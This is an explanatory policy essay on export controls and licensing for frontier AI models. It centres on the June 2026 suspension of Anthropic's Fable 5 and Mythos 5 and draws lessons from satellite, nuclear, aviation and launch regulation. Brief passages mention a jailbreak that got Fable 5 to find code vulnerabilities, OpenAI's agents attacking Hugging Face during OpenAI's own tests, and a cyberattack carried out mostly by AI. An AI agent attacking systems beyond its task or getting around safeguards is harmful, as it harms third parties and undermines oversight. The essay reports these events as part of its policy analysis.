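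In October 1998, before this argument was settled, Congress ordered communications satellites back onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. A company then needed an arms licence to sell a television satellite to Britain as well as to China. The rules also applied to foreign products containing controlled American components, so a French satellite with one such component needed Washington's permission to launch on a Chinese rocket.

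The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. China launched one in 2005 and another in 2007. Despite the name, the satellites contained some American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges that included wrongly classifying electronic parts that ended up in such satellites, and Thales stopped offering the line.

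American satellite manufacturers lost business, though people disagree about how much of the loss the export controls caused. *The Economist*, citing figures from *The Space Review*, reported in 2008 that the companies' average share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent since. The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. But the telecommunications boom also ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were improving. Customers also order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares substantially.

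In a Commerce Department survey, companies in the industry said export controls had cost them about $1 billion to $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. This estimate is the more useful one because the survey asked about particular sales, though the companies wanted looser rules and so had a reason to overstate their losses. On either estimate, the rules harmed the industry but did not destroy it.

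Only Congress could reverse its decision, and that took more than a decade. In 2012 the State and Defense Departments reported that most communications satellites could safely be removed from the munitions list. Congress agreed in January 2013, and the Commerce Department regained control over their export in 2014. Sales to China and launches on Chinese rockets remained forbidden.

The ban on Chinese launches has the best security argument of any part of the policy. It kept American engineers away from Chinese launch sites and denied China the income. But China still improved its rockets, and in 2007 it launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria. Treating satellite sales to allies as arms deals added little protection and gave European companies a reason to design satellites without American parts.

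### From chips to model weights

The Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. One was a score that multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The other was how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

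312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's score was just over the limit of 4,800, and its data-exchange rate reached the second limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Like the 280 km missile, it was legal by a small margin. A faster chip, the H800, was legal for the same reason until October 2023, when officials dropped the data-exchange test. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

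The United States has since tightened its controls and then loosened them. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a score of 2,368. The Trump administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them. In January 2026 it let officials approve case-by-case sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high. Supporters of these sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American chips. Opponents reply that those developers lack computing power more than anything else.

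In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the models themselves. Its rule required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the US and close allies. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Under the second exemption, the control would loosen automatically as open models improved, which avoided a mistake of the satellite law.

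The same rule capped chip sales to most of the world, and Nvidia and several governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The control on weights was still unenforced in June 2026, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). By then the government was promoting AI exports. A July 2025 White House order called for the "global deployment" of American AI, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

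### The events of June 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. He had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

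Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But another clause preserves government departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He included deemed exports, so the order covered foreigners in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in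 real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Reddie recounts that an Amazon researcher had found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told the government.

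In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said the jailbreak it had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

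More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to impose them. Its rules cover sending software or technical knowledge to someone, whereas Anthropic's customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. The government's best argument is that using a sufficiently capable model is like receiving technical knowledge, but no court has decided whether the law covers such use.

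On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of around 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The same day OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI had been asked but not ordered to limit the release. Two White House offices had raised concerns about cyberattacks and misuse by hostile governments, and officials would approve customers one at a time, according to Kundu's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

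OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a full release. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, in a post quoted by CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

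The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company added safeguards and agreed to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI got permission to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran further tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

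### A licence without published criteria

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI strategy as a White House adviser, thought the voluntary scheme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He has a tie to OpenAI, one of the two companies affected, and opens his essay, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by saying that it does not give the company's views. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who would grant approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard.

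Ball also doubted that they could write a good standard quickly. Few of them had worked on frontier AI, and the testing centre's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Even a good standard might be out of date by September. Still, Ball had warned about catastrophic risks himself, and he blamed other advisers for spending a year dismissing them.

Ball was too pessimistic about the refusals, since both companies had permission to release publicly within about two weeks. But approval did not settle his main point. Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* reported in July that officials were still deciding case by case, without a fixed framework. A missile exporter can look up the 500 kg and 300 km limits, and a launch company knows how many expected casualties the FAA allows. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have designed their safeguards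 to meet the government's requirements, because the government had not published any.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train for it or teach attackers something. The government could still publish the level of risk it will accept, the kinds of attacker a safeguard must resist, and a deadline for its decision. The order uses classified tests to determine which models the scheme covers, and it does not specify what result would make a model safe to release.

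### What the satellite case predicts

The satellite rules gave foreign manufacturers a chance to compete, and AI controls could do the same for foreign developers much faster. Alcatel took about six years to put a supposedly ITAR-free satellite into orbit, whereas a business that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch suppliers in days. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg rivals more expensive American models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called it a result of America "tying itself in knots", in part over government approval of models.

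Contrary to his argument, the restrictions cannot have caused K3, because Moonshot must have done most of its work on the model before Lutnick wrote his letter. But K3 does show that customers have an alternative. Security could get worse if they move to an open-weight model, because its developer cannot watch for misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps data from Fable 5's users for 30 days to detect jailbreaks and shut down attacks.

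Chips are harder to replace than satellites were. European companies could already build a good satellite in 1999, whereas China still has trouble making the most advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted sales of the machines it would need. The satellite case is therefore weaker evidence against chip controls than against controls on access to models. India's engine is a closer comparison, because India eventually made its own, but only about 20 years after Russia withdrew the technology.

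Uncertainty harmed satellite exporters as much as refusals did. Customers had to book a rocket and arrange insurance years ahead but could not be sure when an American licence would arrive, so a European satellite was the safer choice. AI companies have less time to absorb a delay. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, 19 days offline is about a sixth of it. Foreign customers also learned that a dispute between an American company and its government could cut off their access overnight, as happened to a bank in Frankfurt that relied on Fable 5.

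According to Eastland and Cook, both companies thought the restrictions were excessive for the problems officials had found, and the companies' complaints helped prompt the administration's plan for a FINRA-style standards body. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. The government had earlier blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but without published criteria, Anthropic could not show that officials had treated it like any other company.

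The US security gain in return is hard to judge, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor and the government has not published its evidence. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, removing Fable 5 protected almost nobody while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The government's argument is stronger for Mythos 5, because Anthropic itself had held back that model's predecessor from wide release over its hacking ability. Limiting such a model to organisations that defend critical infrastructure gives them time to repair weaknesses before attackers can find them.

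But nationality was the wrong test for this purpose. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have used Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team could not. Export law sorts people by country because it was written with foreign armies in mind, but a jailbreak works equally well for anyone. The rule on deemed exports would also badly disrupt work inside AI companies. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the US. Many have probably become permanent residents or citizens since, but others would need a licence to do their jobs.

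Export controls are much better suited to model weights than to model access. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but not a copy held by a foreign government. In June 2026 the US was controlling access to two models but not enforcing its rule on weights. A licence requirement for weights will not stop a thief, but it can make strong security a condition of storing them abroad, and it would not affect ordinary customers.

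## Whether these models concentrate economic power

Reactor licences, aircraft certificates and export controls all cost companies money and give officials power over them. Some critics of AI licensing conclude from this that the cost of complying favours large companies, even if every official is honest. Others conclude that licensing gives the state lasting control over who may build advanced AI. The most suspicious predict a pact in which a few companies accept government control and the government keeps out their competitors.

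### Clark and the power of regulators

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, warned about state control in a June 2024 essay looking back on the model. He argued that policy is a ratchet because governments rarely give back a power, so whatever they receive today is the least they will have in future. Willison (2024), who quoted the passage on his blog, noted that Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models.

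Clark increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, restrict large open models or create new agencies. He cited the NRC's apparent "chilling effect" on reactor construction as a warning, and said people should fear the "power structures encoded by these regulatory ideas". He still saw some merit in the proposals, but thought that people who expect AI to destroy humanity can come to see almost any measure as justified and may not notice how much opposition they provoke. He preferred government monitoring of what AI can do and support for independent measurement of it.

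Clark co-founded Anthropic and has led its policy work, according to TIME's *Jack Clark*. Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. It says this is because the risks have become much clearer since 2024. Its June framework also suggests ways to limit the agency, such as making it go to court, but does not include an expiry date, which would be the most direct answer to a ratchet.

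History supports Clark only in part. Congress took more than a decade to correct its mistake on communications satellites. But the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and the Trump administration dropped Biden's worldwide limits on chip sales before companies had to comply. An expiry date would at least force Congress to vote again. The ban on most safety rules for space passengers has an expiry date, though Congress has extended the ban several times.

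### Howard, LeCun, Andreessen and Sacks

Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI with free software. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a pen. He expected that a law requiring safe models would therefore lead companies to keep the full model and sell the public a restricted version. People inside those companies would have much better tools than their rivals or regulators, and could use them to build the next model faster. The board that decided who could join them might become the most powerful group in the world.

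Howard would regulate uses, such as connecting AI to medical equipment, and leave development alone, arguing that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument. OpenAI's agents carried it out during one of OpenAI's own tests, which a law on customers' uses would probably not have covered.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long feared that regulating open-source AI would leave a few American and Chinese companies in control, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. At the time he worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models. After Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI in November 2025, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into shutting out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting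 AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised about €1 billion, TechCentral.ie reports. In remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026), he said that governments should regulate how people deploy AI but not research and development.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) predicted that sincere believers in AI risk would help chief executives create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He compared this to a story economists tell about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), he said big companies wanted a barrier that only firms with "fleets of lawyers" could cross. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Stratechery, *An Interview with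 Marc Andreessen about AI*), which invests in AI start-ups, and he was also a director of Meta.

Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis. The largest banks are now much bigger than in 2008, but several of them grew by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before the law existed. Better evidence for his case is that people almost stopped founding banks after 2009. But Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in 2014 that at least three-quarters of this drop would have happened without new regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

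In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, replied to one of Clark's posts by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The libertarian magazine Reason had argued earlier that year that Amodei's preferred rules would leave Anthropic with less competition. When Amodei proposed giving the government power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more accusations of this kind.

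In August 2026, on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Dario Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the proposed agency to the DMV, the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in long queues for approval, while China imposed no such delay.

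Most of these critics would gain from looser rules, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. Anthropic has at least as much at stake, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May. But if strict rules protected large AI companies, more of those companies should be asking for them. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund, with more than $100 million, that opposes strict state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, also supported different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the state sue violators, while OpenAI's did neither, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

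### What $50 million means to a large company and a small one

Suppose that an AI licence costs every developer $50 million a year for evaluators, security staff, lawyers and reports. The share of revenue that each company spends on it depends entirely on its size:

| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 50% |

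The cost would barely affect the largest company, while the smallest would have to raise its prices sharply or find an investor to pay for compliance. An agency could make its own fees proportional to revenue, but not the cost of work inside the company, such as guarding model weights.

Delay can cost a new company even more. Suppose it spends $40 million a month on staff and rented chips, and waits six months for permission to release its first model. The wait costs $240 million, nearly five times the annual compliance bill. An established developer that waits as long can keep selling its older models.

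Secrecy also favours companies that already work with the government. Trump's June 2026 order uses classified tests, so a developer that wants to discuss the results in detail needs staff with security clearances. An American company can get approval to handle classified information only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors it. A company that already sells to the Pentagon is likely to have this approval.

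Large companies can also send more people to the committees that write technical standards. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, so those firms often help write the rules. The resulting rules can favour those firms even without corruption, because engineers naturally design tests around their own way of building models.

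The rules could be hardest on developers of open-weight models. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) explains that protection against AI-assisted hacking now depends largely on measures that nobody can enforce once the weights are public, such as smaller models that screen users' requests. If a licence required developers to be able to recall their models, no open-weight developer could qualify. A regulator could instead test the model with its safeguards removed and allow publication if it lacked the dangerous ability. This test would still bar the most capable open models.

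Complying with existing AI laws probably costs a developer far less than $50 million. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used several language models to estimate how much work an early version of New York's RAISE Act would create for a developer. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000, or at most about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. This is weak evidence, because the estimates are guesses and companies have published little about their actual costs. The Act also requires no licence, so it is a poor guide to what licensing would cost.

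a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen's firm, objects that state laws burden even small developers, who cannot easily keep their products out of one state or pass on the cost. This is a stronger argument against 50 different laws than against a single national one. It also applies less to the laws on frontier models, which exempt most small developers.

### Reactor makers and utilities

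Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all must obey safety rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Reactors, airliners and rockets are better comparisons because they are also expensive to develop, and all three industries have ended up with only a few large companies.

Four American companies sold large reactors in the early 1970s: Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for about 30 years. Westinghouse's owner bought Combustion Engineering's former nuclear business in 2000. The French company Framatome took over Babcock & Wilcox's reactor services, and General Electric combined its nuclear business with Hitachi's. All four companies had entered the market under federal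 licensing, and they merged or sold their nuclear businesses after utilities stopped ordering reactors. Regulation was only one reason the orders stopped, along with weak electricity demand and high interest rates.

Fewer companies now own nuclear power plants, too. About 100 utilities owned at least part of a reactor in 1991. Today one company, Constellation, runs 21 of the country's 95 reactors. Most of this change came after states opened their electricity markets to competition, when some utilities sold their plants and others merged.

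The fixed costs of regulation encouraged these mergers. The NRC's annual fee of about $5.6 million is the same for any large reactor, so an owner pays twice as much per unit of electricity at a 600-megawatt reactor as at a 1,200-megawatt one. Security and training also cost less per reactor when a company has many. Dominion closed its small Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 2013, blaming low electricity prices and its failure to buy other nearby reactors over which it could spread costs. But the fee is only a few percent of a reactor's annual operating cost, so it would rarely close a plant by itself.

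Licensing has not kept out every newcomer. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power, a start-up founded in 2016, permission to build a test reactor with an unusual design. Kairos also had federal funding, and NuScale's $500 million bill shows why a newcomer needs wealthy backers.

### Airlines and aircraft makers

American aviation had two kinds of licensing for 40 years, and they affected competition very differently. The FAA and its predecessors judged whether an airline was safe. From 1938 another agency, soon named the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided whether the public needed the airline, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled service between states and approved none.

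Congress ended most of these controls in 1978 and abolished the board at the end of 1984. New airlines soon entered the market, although the FAA still required safety certificates. This is strong evidence that safety licensing need not protect existing companies, and that licensing based on market need almost certainly will. It also shows that Clark's ratchet can be reversed, though this took four decades. An AI licensing law should therefore forbid officials from considering whether the market needs another developer.

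Aircraft manufacturing became concentrated for different reasons. In the 1970s three American companies, Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, made large airliners. Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making them after losing about $2.5 billion on its TriStar. McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, after American antitrust officials concluded that McDonnell Douglas no longer had much effect on competition for airliners. Airbus, founded in 1970, got its aircraft certified and used large loans from European governments to become Boeing's equal. It needed so much help mainly because designing an airliner costs billions of dollars, which a manufacturer earns back only after selling hundreds of aircraft.

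The later history of smaller jets supports both sides. Bombardier of Canada spent more than $5 billion on its C Series and got it certified in 2015. It then struggled to sell the aircraft against Boeing and Airbus, and in 2017 the US threatened tariffs of about 300 percent after a complaint from Boeing. That October, Bombardier agreed to give Airbus control of the programme. Trade policy and the strength of its rivals nearly stopped the C Series after it had passed certification.

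Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a regional jet in 2008 and had to rearrange the plane's wiring and electronics years later to satisfy safety officials. In 2023 it gave up without a certificate, after spending about 1 trillion yen, or more than $7 billion. The company had little recent experience of proving an airliner safe, which Boeing and Airbus do routinely. An AI company that had passed a regulator's tests before would have the same advantage of experience over a new one, even if the tests were fair.

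### SpaceX

SpaceX started in 2002, when launching a rocket already required an FAA licence. Its first three rockets failed, and the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract that December to carry cargo to the International Space Station. In 2025 SpaceX launched Falcon rockets about 165 times, roughly three-quarters of all American commercial launches and about half of the world's orbital launches.

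Better technology explains much of this lead. SpaceX has landed and reused boosters since 2017, while most of its competitors threw theirs away after one flight. SpaceX is also its own largest customer, since most of its launches carry satellites for its Starlink internet service. NASA's money helped it survive its early years.

Safety licensing did not prevent SpaceX, a poor start-up, from overtaking rich incumbents, probably because the FAA considers only whether a rocket endangers the public. SpaceX had more trouble with the government as a customer than as a regulator. In 2006, antitrust officials let Boeing and Lockheed Martin combine their rocket businesses, and the joint company became the only supplier of most large military launches. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete, and the Air Force approved Falcon 9 for military satellites the next year.

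The launch industry therefore shows that licensing doesn't always protect existing companies, and that an industry can come to depend on one company even when the regulator doesn't keep rivals out. SpaceX now has a large staff that knows the FAA's rules, so a newcomer may find the licensing process harder than SpaceX does. But Rocket Lab and Blue Origin have both reached orbit under the same system, and their biggest problem is matching SpaceX's prices.

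### Concentration in AI without licences

AI was already concentrated before California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier safety, took effect in January 2026. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated the shares of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025. Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. American antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results:

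40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. But the leaders can change quickly. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had half of enterprise spending on language models in 2023 and Anthropic had 12 percent, and Anthropic has since overtaken it. Open-weight models had about 11 percent in 2025, but spending understates their use because many people run them without paying the developer.

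Amodei told his critics in August that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Open-weight models help only partly, he said, because someone still needs chips to run them. Anthropic's reported computing commitments of $518 billion over a decade average almost $52 billion a year, so a $50 million compliance bill would be about 0.1 percent of its average annual computing costs. Any rival that could afford comparable computing could therefore cover the bill too.

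That reply does not help a company that competes by training models cheaply. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, estimated that someone could train Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, for less than $1 million. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists behind the newsletter, also note that the cost of training an image-recognition model to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For an efficient developer, licensing could easily cost more than training. A high compute threshold would probably exempt the developer of the next Falcon, but a threshold that fell each year to catch cheaper dangerous models might eventually include it.

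Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration can make AI less safe. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Employers who screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person. A few approved developers would also greatly influence what people can say to a chatbot and how it responds. These dangers exist without licensing, but a rule that reduced the number of models would make them worse.

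### Deals between governments and large companies

Governments can become involved with large companies through financial deals as well as safety rules. In October 2025 the Trump administration and the owners of Westinghouse agreed to arrange at least $80 billion of new reactors using Westinghouse designs. In return, the government may get 20 percent of what Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. The US government could therefore profit from Westinghouse's success while the NRC reviews competing designs. This gives outsiders a reason to distrust future licensing decisions, even though the deal did not arise from licensing.

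The restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when officials approved OpenAI's customers, came closest to such a pact in AI. But OpenAI disliked the arrangement, and the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, so if there was a cartel, it protected its members poorly.

Restrictions on open-weight models are a more plausible route to concentrated economic power. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned policymakers about such models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". OpenAI replied that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, and it has released an open model itself. Both companies may sincerely fear misuse, but they would also gain if customers had fewer free alternatives to their paid services.

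In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to abandon their commitment to liberty and the wide spread of AI once the danger is visible enough, and to insist on permission. Officials would then likely be more tempted to favor a few familiar companies, which they may find easier to control than hundreds of developers. A useful test in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is whether someone could misuse the system a proposal creates to concentrate power in a few firms. The planned standards body could fail that test if membership became compulsory and its largest members controlled the examinations. Hassabis's proposal for a board with a majority of independent experts would reduce this risk.

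### Exemptions, public tests and antitrust law

Amodei says Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Its June framework exempts developers below its limits of $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching such a threshold. WIRED pointed out that a few might, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

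The exemption protects developers well while they are small. It does less for a new company that raises $2 billion to challenge Anthropic but has no revenue yet, the kind of rival an incumbent would most want to delay. European rules cover more models. CSIS notes that their compute thresholds are lower than in most US bills, and officials can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.

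A sudden threshold also gives companies a reason to stop growing. American accounting rules introduced after the Enron scandal were stricter for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that some firms just below the limit invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay under it. If a $50 million obligation began at $500 million in revenue, a developer reaching that threshold would face a cost equal to a tenth of its revenue all at once. Regulators could avoid this jump by adding the duties in stages.

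Public testing would remove part of the fixed cost. If a government laboratory ran the main tests for free, a start-up would not have to develop its own tests or hire an evaluator. Anthropic's framework allows for government testing, but the annual budget of the US centre for testing AI would not cover one $50 million review. SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster in California. The cluster could reduce what researchers and small companies spend on chips, though no state is likely to provide enough computing to train a frontier model.

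Amodei's June essay also suggests that the government approve several competing private evaluators. Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019, and this part of the plan fits Clark's later warning about new bureaucracies. Competition could shorten queues and lower prices, but the government would have to stop evaluators from competing by being lenient. A few firms could also come to dominate evaluation, as in accounting, where four firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies.

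Antitrust law can address problems of economic power that safety licences would neither cause nor fix. In January 2025, for example, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on the more than $20 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing and engineers, and make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers.

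From 1970 Congress required nuclear regulators to check whether a commercial reactor licence would strengthen an illegal monopoly. In 1979 the NRC upheld licence conditions that made the owners of the Davis-Besse and Perry plants in Ohio carry electricity over their lines for small city-owned utilities that competed with them for customers. Congress ended these reviews for new applications in 2005. An AI licence could similarly require a developer to sell access to its models on equal terms to companies that compete with its own products. This would help companies that build products on those models, but not companies trying to train their own.

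The details of a law also indicate who would gain from it. In its framework, Anthropic rejects federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws, unless the national rules are at least as strict as its own strongest proposals. It also holds that obeying the national rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's framework described preemption far more fully than the tests and thresholds that would replace state law. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably ask for immunity, and Anthropic does not. That counts against the accusation of regulatory capture, though it does not show how Congress would change the plan or who would benefit from the final law.

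### Decisions left to chief executives

Without licensing, someone still has to decide which models are safe enough to release. *Taxi Driver*, an essay on the August dispute, points out that companies now make most of these decisions themselves. The essay accepts that regulation can protect insiders, as New York's limit on taxi permits did. But it quotes Amodei's reply that his critics "underrate the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes".

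War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Harm from a released model would come more slowly than harm from a nuclear attack, through people who misused the model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

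The checks inside these companies have a mixed record. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him. Anthropic has an independent trust that can choose most of its directors, but the trust has never publicly overruled the company's leaders. Amodei wants AI companies to adopt stronger checks than these. He warns that a company can grow strong enough to capture a state or act like one, as the East India Company did, and doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to either governments or companies.

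Licensing would add an outside decision-maker, but it would not necessarily make the decision more democratic. Moving a decision from one executive to one official, as Lutnick's letter did in June, leaves power just as concentrated. Published standards and quick court review would give that official less room for favouritism.
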